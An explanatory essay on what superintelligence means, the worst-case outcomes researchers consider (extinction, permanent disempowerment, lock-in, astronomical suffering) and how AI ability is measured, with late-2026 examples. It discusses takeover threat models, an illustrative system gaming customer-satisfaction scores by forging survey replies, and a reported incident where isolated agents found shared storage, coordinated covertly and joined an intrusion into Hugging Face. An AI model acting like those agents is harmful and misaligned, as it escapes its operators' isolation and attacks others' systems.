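# What superintelligence would look like and the worst cases researchers consider

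## What superintelligence and worst case mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all fields, from physics to persuasion. Researchers often call it artificial superintelligence (ASI) and distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. No superintelligence exists yet. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Predictions of superintelligence's effects range from utopia to human extinction. Much of that disagreement is real, but some of it comes from people using "superintelligence" and "worst case" to mean different things.

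### Bostrom's definition

Most discussions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose abilities go far beyond ours, one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*).

Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" is loose, since he gives no number and doesn't make clear whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best living specialist. Other wordings specify the best humans. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared the machine with "the best human brains in practically every field". Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, quotes a later version about "the best current human minds", which Bostrom concedes is vague. So the system has to be far better than the best physicist at physics and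 the best negotiator at negotiation. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They are limited to 2010 technology because with later technology they might build an ASI first and give it the problem.

"Cognitive performance" covers whatever a system gets done by thinking, such as proofs, plans and diagnoses, regardless of how it does the thinking. Bostrom's 1998 paper allows for a digital computer or cultured brain tissue, and both the paper and the book leave open whether the system is conscious. Someone who believes no machine really understands anything can therefore still accept that a machine might be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

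The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes chess programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. It also excludes AlphaZero, a later Google program that reached superhuman play at only three board games, Go, chess and shogi. Bostrom calls such systems "domain-specific" superintelligences. Wilks points out that the definition has to cover many domains because computers have long outdone people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic. The word "virtually" is there because some tasks leave no room for improvement. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a competent person can always force a draw. A superintelligence only needs to play such a game perfectly.

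### Speed, collective and quality forms

Bostrom distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter of his book on these forms, compares them to the ways a baker could improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), is a brain emulation, a computer model accurate enough to think as the brain does. At ten thousand times biological speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since four hours would amount to about four and a half years. The outside world would seem nearly frozen to it. Bostrom writes that a friend's dropped teacup would sink toward the carpet for several hours, though a fall from table height works out at a little over one.

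A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", a phrase the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry takes from Bostrom. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Bostrom's 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community from superintelligence because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person can, such as holding a conversation.

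Adding more minds may not increase intelligence in this way. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* objects that Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people, while a vastly larger scientific profession has not produced proportionally more Newtons. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. On either account, adding people may help little. AI collectives might do better than human ones because, as Genewein and colleagues note, copies of an AI system could share what they learn directly, while people have to use speech and writing. Genewein and colleagues also warn that the effort of coordinating a large group could cancel out the gains.

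A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, no matter how many of them try or how long they take. Similarly, chimpanzees could not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, no matter how many of them tried or how much one was sped up. This is the hardest form of superintelligence to picture, because any example a person can follow is a poor one.

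The forms are initially good at different things. For instance, a collective, unlike a single fast mind, needs tasks it can split into parts. But Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all could reach the same results.

### Ability, goals and power

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Because this kind of skill can serve any end, he argues that almost any final goal can, in principle, go with almost any degree of intelligence, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, an extremely intelligent system might have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about what is possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a system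 the goal they intended.

The 2014 definition covers virtually all domains, presumably including reflection on what is worth doing. Critics find it hard to believe that a system better at this than every moral philosopher would go on counting sand. They think the thesis is safe only if "intelligence" means the narrower skill of finding means to ends. The 2012 paper gives a partial reply, which is that an agent might reason flawlessly about means and still lack whatever it takes to be motivated by moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational without being stupid. This argument supports the claim that a highly intelligent system could spend its time counting sand, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

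Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without malice, as when a company trains a system to raise customer satisfaction scores and the system learns to forge survey replies. The stakes could be far higher with a superintelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how such a system could cause human extinction, either because its preferences conflict with human existence or because it is indifferent to humans and ends their existence incidentally. Alignment does not guarantee safety, because an aligned system serves its users' intentions, and some users have terrible intentions.

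Power is different from ability. A superintelligence on a sealed computer, with no network and nobody reading its output, would have enormous ability and almost no power, while many mediocre rulers have had great power. The usual argument for linking the two comes from human history. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, argues that people dominate the Earth because of their brains, since their muscles and teeth are nothing special. That is a good reason to expect ability to lead to power sometimes, but it took humans many thousands of years and a great deal of cooperation. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* goes straight from superior intelligence to the power to end human life in half a sentence. Genewein and colleagues are more careful. They describe ASI as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and don't assume that it could cure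 aging or restore the climate.

### Existential catastrophe and four terrible outcomes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Unlike other disasters, such a catastrophe leaves no chance of recovery. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, but *Existential Risks* classes it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually rebuild. A worldwide regime of that kind that never ended would rule out recovery, and the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry lists "permanent global totalitarianism" beside extinction.

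Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone is much worse than one that kills 99 percent, and that the difference between these two wars is far greater than the difference between the second and peace, because the survivors could still have a history perhaps a billion years long.

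*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts existential risks by how far civilization gets before it fails. Humanity may die out early, stop progressing permanently, reach its technological peak in a dismal state, or reach it in good condition and later fall into ruin. For superintelligence, sorting by what happens to people and other minds is more useful and gives four main outcomes.

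Extinction is the simplest worst case. A misaligned system, or a person with an engineered virus, might kill everyone within weeks, with no tyranny or prolonged suffering afterward. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under that definition, an AI system that killed every human and continued to exist would not, strictly, have ended humanity. The event could still count as an existential catastrophe because of what was lost.

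Permanent disempowerment means that people lose influence over their future for good. Extinction is one way this could happen, but people could also survive and still be disempowered. For example, AI systems could run the economy, the courts and the armies in a world where everyone has food and a home, but no vote or strike can change anything. This could happen without anyone dying or a human dictator taking charge. Whether such a world would have lost most of humanity's potential depends on how much of that potential lay in people deciding their own future, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

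Lock-in means that a political order or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change. Researchers worry most about lock-in by a small group, which could use AI police and soldiers to make its rule unbreakable. This would not be misalignment, because the machines would be doing what their users intended, and some humans would still be in control. Most of the population might survive, and might even live comfortably.

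Astronomical suffering is suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. Writers on the subject call the danger of it s-risk. It could happen even in a society that avoided everything described above. If computer programs can feel pain, a free and prosperous democracy might run trillions of suffering programs without ever finding out. The main question here is therefore consciousness, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open.

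These outcomes can also combine. A permanent dictatorship might be cruel, and might eventually kill everyone. But a safeguard against one outcome may do nothing to prevent another. For example, an AI system that never disobeyed would prevent a machine takeover, but it would also be very useful to a dictator.

### Two senses of "worst case"

"Worst case" can mean the worst outcome anyone thinks possible, or the worst outcome plausible enough to plan for. Engineers normally mean the second. A town may design a levee for the kind of flood that comes once in a hundred years, knowing that a bigger one could happen.

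The worst possible outcome is a poor guide to action by itself. Bostrom illustrates this in a 2013 paper with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. A vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy could reach Earth and destroy it at any moment, whatever people here had decided. Every action therefore has doom as its worst case, so maximin implies doing whatever is most enjoyable if doom is coming, which Bostrom describes as partying. He proposes a different rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe and so takes likelihood into account.

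People who confuse the two senses of "worst case" can argue even when they agree on how likely each outcome is. Suppose a researcher says the worst case is a universe full of minds in torment, meaning only that nothing rules it out. An official takes this as a forecast, finds it absurd, and replies that the worst case is a few years of mass unemployment. The researcher then thinks the official is claiming that nothing worse could happen, and finds that absurd too.

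Specifying "worst possible" or "worst plausible" removes that ambiguity but doesn't settle where plausibility begins, which is hard to decide when the risk estimates are themselves unreliable. Bostrom points out that a very small risk estimate can be less trustworthy than it looks, because the analysis behind it may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

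The threshold also depends on what the planning would cost. Genewein and colleagues argue for preparing because rapid progress far beyond human ability "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this requires only that such progress be possible, which is a weak basis for a plan. But the preparation they have in mind is mostly more research, which costs little compared with what is at stake, so a weak basis may be enough. A proposal as expensive as halting AI development needs either a higher probability or an argument, like Bostrom's, that the loss would be large enough to make up for a low one.

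## How ability beyond the human level is graded

Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" doesn't specify an amount, and researchers have tried several ways to measure one. Some compare AI systems with individual people or large groups. Others use a measure that doesn't involve comparison with people, such as how accurately a system predicts text. The choice of measure can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

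### Percentiles of skilled adults

A widely used scale from Google DeepMind, presented in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates how well a system performs and, separately, the range of tasks it covers. It measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English.

| Level | Minimum performance | Example with a narrow range |
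|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

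A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks don't count. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, even though these systems already wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still put systems of about 2024 at Level 1.

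The rating depends heavily on the word "most". Morris and colleagues don't name a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and still below 100, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They also leave the list of tasks open, which Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, consider the central unsolved problem. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a system has to be either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels paper, offers a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities a test should cover, because existing tests miss many of them and rarely make solid comparisons with people.

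Even with these gaps, the levels help explain why companies can disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 probably best matches many existing definitions of AGI. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which they place at Level 4. Fletcher and Khan describe a stranger criterion from leaked documents, under which OpenAI and Microsoft could not declare AGI until ChatGPT had generated $100 billion in profits, a test of commercial success at least as much as of the system's ability.

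For superintelligence, the scale's bigger weakness is at the top. Four of the five levels describe degrees of human ability, and the fifth covers everything beyond the best human. A system slightly better than the best person at every task would get the same rating as one that was a million times better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might also do things nobody can do, such as talking with animals, but percentiles can't measure a skill that no human has.

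### A score over every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without the human yardstick. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything the agent can act on and receive rewards from, such as a game or a maze. At each step the agent gets an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Its score is:

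Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

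There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor. If the problems that matter most aren't simple, the score wrongly rewards a preference for simple explanations.

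Deep Blue was superb at chess but scores very low on this measure, because it could do nothing else and chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had worked and usually repeating the best one.

The score gives more weight to tasks with shorter descriptions, and such tasks can still be very hard. A few lines can specify how to factor large numbers as a task, whereas a full description of running a hospital would be enormous, so factoring counts for vastly more. This weighting is odd for judging what a superintelligence could do in the world. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the score to tasks of present or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that make the score attractive.

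One of those guarantees is that the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. It updates those probabilities as observations come in, then considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A specialized program could still beat AIXI on a particular test, but no agent can get a higher weighted average score across all environments.

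No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because no program can reliably find the shortest description of an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the score into a practical test. A tester can generate environments at random and try an agent on each, but the result depends partly on the programming language used to measure the length of descriptions, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

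No one knows where people fall on this scale, either. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for handling human senses. Genewein and colleagues therefore don't use the score to set a threshold. They use it to describe intelligence as a continuum that runs well past the human level and ends at AIXI, which they call Universal AI.

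### Fields of experts and countries of geniuses

To set a threshold for superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues return to comparisons with people, but in very large groups. They define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, the same as Level 2. A superintelligence has to outperform the tens of thousands of experts described earlier, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That is roughly like finishing a research field's decade of work on one problem within a year. A system that only equaled human experts at everything would fall between the two, although Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence.

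One AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it's unclear whether to compare that with a person or a crowd. The bar was set this high partly because requiring the system to outperform a crowd mostly avoids that question.

They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its performance. They rejected it partly because it might set the bar much higher, since people with good AI tools could keep contributing long after the AI had passed them. It also encourages the mistaken view that people are needed only to improve the system's performance. Even if nobody could improve on the system's reasoning, people would still have to direct it toward results they find worthwhile. For example, a machine that designs houses better than any architect still needs the family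 to tell it what they want.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar threshold in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work independently on tasks that would take a person days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy only has to be somewhat better than the best people alive, so most of the advantage comes from the number of copies and their speed.

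The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, uses milestones in AI research instead, because it expects AI that improves AI to drive later progress. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder can do the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all the intellectual work in the field, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at that work. A superintelligence is vastly better than any human at every cognitive task.

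In the project's later forecasting model, a superintelligence must be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. In chess, a typical grandmaster has a rating of about 2,500 and the highest any person has reached is about 2,880, so a superintelligence would need a rating of around 3,640. The strongest chess programs have roughly that rating, although their ratings come mostly from playing one another. Few other professions have a comparable rating, so applying the rule to medicine or diplomacy would first require creating one.

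### Competence and coordination

Whether a million geniuses amount to a superintelligence depends on how well they work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model from Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence, which is skill at particular tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as an organization grows.

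In their worked example, output per worker peaks when a firm has 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1 members, where c is the members' average coordination. At c = 0.75, typical of the example's human specialists, the best size is six. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because each new member raises the others' productivity by more than the extra meetings and misunderstandings lower it. The authors admit that the exact formula is a little "ad hoc" and present its consequences as features of a model, not forecasts.

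They use this threshold to define four grades of AI:

- Minimal AGI is at least as good as the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination.
- Supercompetent AI is better than every human at every task but has not crossed the coordination threshold.
- Supercooperative AI has crossed the threshold, though it may be no better than many people at any given task.
- Superintelligence is better than every human at every task and at coordination, and has crossed the threshold too.

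The surprising category is supercooperative AI, in which a single giant firm of fairly ordinary AI workers could take over production in a large enough market because it would keep getting more efficient as it grew. According to Imas and colleagues, human organizations can't keep doing this because attention is limited, knowledge gets lost when one person hands work to another, and employees have their own goals. Copies of one AI system might avoid much of this inefficiency.

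Shane Legg co-authored all three DeepMind papers and the 2007 score, but the three papers define superintelligence differently. Morris and colleagues require a system to beat every individual. Genewein and colleagues require it to beat a well-organized field of experts, and Imas and colleagues add a condition about teamwork.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Developers train these models to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to each possibility. The loss on each token in the text, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average loss.

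Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0, which average 0.69 nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, which here is 2. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it had two equally likely options for each token. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Predicting text well can require understanding it. For example, following a proof helps in predicting its last line. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools to AI developers, reports that the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 relied on loss and perplexity more than on standard tests for this kind of reason. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work, and that training a huge model to predict text can be seen as roughly approximating that ideal predictor.

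Ordinary tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts the highest score a model can legitimately get at around 93 percent. The research group Epoch AI gets around such ceilings by combining many tests into one index, on which the best score rose from about 147 in April 2025 to about 159 in March 2026. The index ranks models, but that twelve-point gain doesn't clearly show what more the newer model can do.

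In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' record on this measure, which had been improving unusually fast that year. On November 30 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Perplexity is practical because a company can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model, and the result is a single number that doesn't depend on a panel of judges.

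In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep building more capable systems this way.

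Comparing models by perplexity can mislead because the figure depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 690 nats. If the developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.69 per token and the perplexity is 2. With 500 longer tokens, the loss is 1.38 per token and the perplexity is about 4, although the predictions as a whole are no worse. Companies could fix this by agreeing on a unit, such as loss per character, and on a secret set of test passages.

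Agreeing on where human ability lies would be harder. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, which nobody would call superhuman in general. A limit on how far AI may exceed people therefore can't be based only on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Setting one would require finding out what models at a given perplexity can do, using the same tests that perplexity was supposed to replace. Perplexity makes more sense as an early warning that triggers closer testing than as the limit itself.

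### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

Mathematics gives the strongest case for a high grade. Genewein and colleagues list several results by AI systems from 2026, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025. Level 5 seems the right grade for finding proofs that no one had managed to find.

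These results also offer a rough version of DeepMind's test. Nobody can hire tens of thousands of experts and confine them to the technology of 2010, but mathematicians did try and fail to solve many of these problems during the 2010s. According to The Quantum Insider (2026), the system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture found the proof on the third day of a run. However, those mathematicians divided their time among thousands of questions, so they set a lower bar than the group DeepMind describes, which would concentrate on one.

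The bar also requires the system to win reliably. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and Retraction Watch (2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. That is remarkable by any earlier standard, but it is not reliable performance.

AI systems earn a lower grade on paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the professionals are typical of their trades, a system at the 50th percentile, the threshold for Level 2, should match or beat them at least half the time. The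 best system is approaching Level 2 but has not reached it.

So AI is at Level 5 in one kind of work and just short of Level 2 in another. Its overall level depends on the mix of tasks tested, which Morris and colleagues don't specify. It would get a very high grade on a list made up mainly of proofs, code and exam questions, but not on a list of freelance projects. DeepMind's bar for superintelligence is easier to apply, because it requires superhuman performance on virtually all tasks and current systems clearly don't achieve that.

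Whether AI has reached Amodei's country of geniuses is harder to judge. Genewein and colleagues cite AI that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and AI that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. This is strong evidence of progress toward the AI Futures Project's superhuman coder, although translating existing code is a different job from doing AI research. It is more doubtful that AI can work alone for weeks, as Amodei's geniuses would. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a review of GPT-6.2 Astra by Theo Browne, who asked the model to make a new level for a video game. It managed a team of helper agents well, but stopped after two hours to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of the agents should use.

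AI looks weaker still at coordination, which is the main thing holding it back on Imas and colleagues' scale. They cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because of lost information, conflicting aims and poor checking. Those agents are old now, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

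Another of their examples is harder to interpret. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, since the agents were acting on false beliefs and neglecting their assigned work. But 700 agents organizing an intrusion without instructions is also a worrying kind of coordination.

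Researchers call ability this uneven "jagged", and its grade depends on how the grader combines the scores for each skill. *Organizing Intelligence* compares a worker with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing to one with 5 in both. Their simple averages are the same, but the paper's model uses the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak points and gives the uneven worker 1.8 and the balanced one 5. This is reasonable for running a business, where one bad step can spoil the product. It is a poor way to judge danger, because a system that is excellent at finding security flaws can do great harm even if it is very bad at everything else. For a similar reason, Morris and colleagues worry about the order in which skills arrive, for example if a system becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning.

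## What a superintelligence could do and what would limit it

Some of a superintelligence's advantages over people would come from running on computers rather than from better reasoning. A program that reasons only as well as a good engineer can think faster than one, keep more in mind and work in ten thousand places at once. How much this helps depends on the job, because some work has to happen in a fixed order and some has to wait for cells to grow or concrete to set.

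### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital intelligence has over the biological kind, all of which grow with computing power.

Input and output speed is how fast a system can take in information and respond. Current language models can read several books in seconds, and more computing power lets them handle more text, video or sensor readings at once. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suspects that people have to build compact mental models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that a machine without that constraint might never develop them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human material seems to give AI systems some of these models, though they aren't sure it gives them enough.

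An AI system can gain processing speed from better hardware, whereas no amount of money will make a person's neurons fire faster. Faster chips complete each step of a line of thought sooner, and more chips let the system follow more lines of thought at once. The returns diminish, however, and current models soon stop improving when they get more and more time on one question.

An AI's working memory grows as its computer gets more memory and faster access to it. A person can hold only a few items in mind, but a large enough system could consider every line of a long program at once.

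Unlike a person, who has one brain for life, an AI system is not tied to any one machine. It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running, or run in parts on several kinds of hardware. Each new generation of chips can therefore improve an existing system.

An AI system can be copied exactly, including everything it has learned as well as its code. A company could train one specialist, start as many copies as its computers can run, and pause them when the work is done. Doubling the computing power would double the number of copies it could run. Copies may also become much cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

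One copy can learn from another's experience by replaying its records. If the copies are similar enough, they can also directly combine the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. More computing power lets more copies gather experience and replay it more often. But a copy that studies another's decisions may not learn to make good ones itself, for example if the record leaves out what the other copy knew at the time.

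### Ten thousand copies for a month

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system for a month, and each thinks 50 times as fast as a person. Each copy gets 50 months of thinking, a little over four years. Together they get:

10,000 copies × 50 × 1/12 of a year ≈ 41,700 person-years

That total counts every hour of the day and night. People work about 2,000 hours a year, so it equals about 182,500 working years, or the work of about 18,000 experts over a decade. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence is the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years. If each copy is as good as an expert, the copies would come close to doing that much work in one month.

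But 41,700 person-years of thinking is very different from one mind thinking for 41,700 years. No copy has thought for more than about four years, so an argument in which every step depends on the one before gets only four years further. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of work that can't be split up. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among N workers, and the rest has to happen in order, the whole team finishes faster than one worker by a factor of:

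1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Faster thinking speeds up a whole job, but extra copies speed up only the part that can be divided among them. If 95 percent of a job is divisible, adding workers can never make it go more than 20 times as fast. If half is divisible, the limit is twice as fast. In the example, 10,000 copies would finish a 95 percent divisible job about 20 times as fast as one copy. Since each copy runs at 50 times human speed, the team would work about 1,000 times as fast as one person and do in a month what would take that person 83 years. If only half the job were divisible, the team would do in a month what would take the person about eight years.

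*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five AI agents on sets of 20 programming tasks. When 18 of the tasks were independent, bigger teams finished sooner. When 16 depended on one another, extra agents made almost no difference. Even on the independent tasks, teams were generally slower than Amdahl's law allows, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did not fall clearly short.

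Identical copies may also waste effort by having the same ideas. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 agents working separately got 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 agents got. Agents in communicating teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the teams' score by 1.27 percent, about twice the gain for agents working separately.

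Companies already run thousands of AI agents at once. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about ten thousand were running at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Researchers did some of the coordinating, moving agents between problems and passing insights from group to group. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much using so many helped.

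A company could avoid most of these losses by giving every copy its own problem. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar point using Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's, under which extra workers are more useful for doing more jobs than for finishing one job sooner. In a month, ten thousand copies could each spend four years of thought on a different disease. That would be a great deal of medical research, but each disease would get only one copy's attention.

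The person-year figure also leaves out time spent waiting for experimental results. Suppose the copies are looking for a drug, and each test on living cells takes a week. A copy running at 50 times human speed could do nearly a year of thinking in that week. With enough laboratory space, the copies could run thousands of tests at once, but if each round depended on the results of the last, they could complete only four rounds in the month. A human team in the same laboratory could also complete four rounds, though it would probably choose its tests less well.

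### One agent, many copies, a market or a set of services

A superintelligence could be a single agent, meaning one system that has goals and plans how to achieve them. Most people picture superintelligence this way. A takeover by AI with the wrong goals requires either a single agent or a group that cooperates closely enough to act like one, because something has to keep pursuing the same aim for as long as the takeover lasts.

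A collective of near-identical AI copies might cooperate very closely. Human organizations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others, but Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. The copies would also share faults, so if training gave one of them an unintended goal, the others would probably have it too. Human groups gain a lot from having members who know different things, so it's less clear how much smarter a group of near-identical copies could be than its members.

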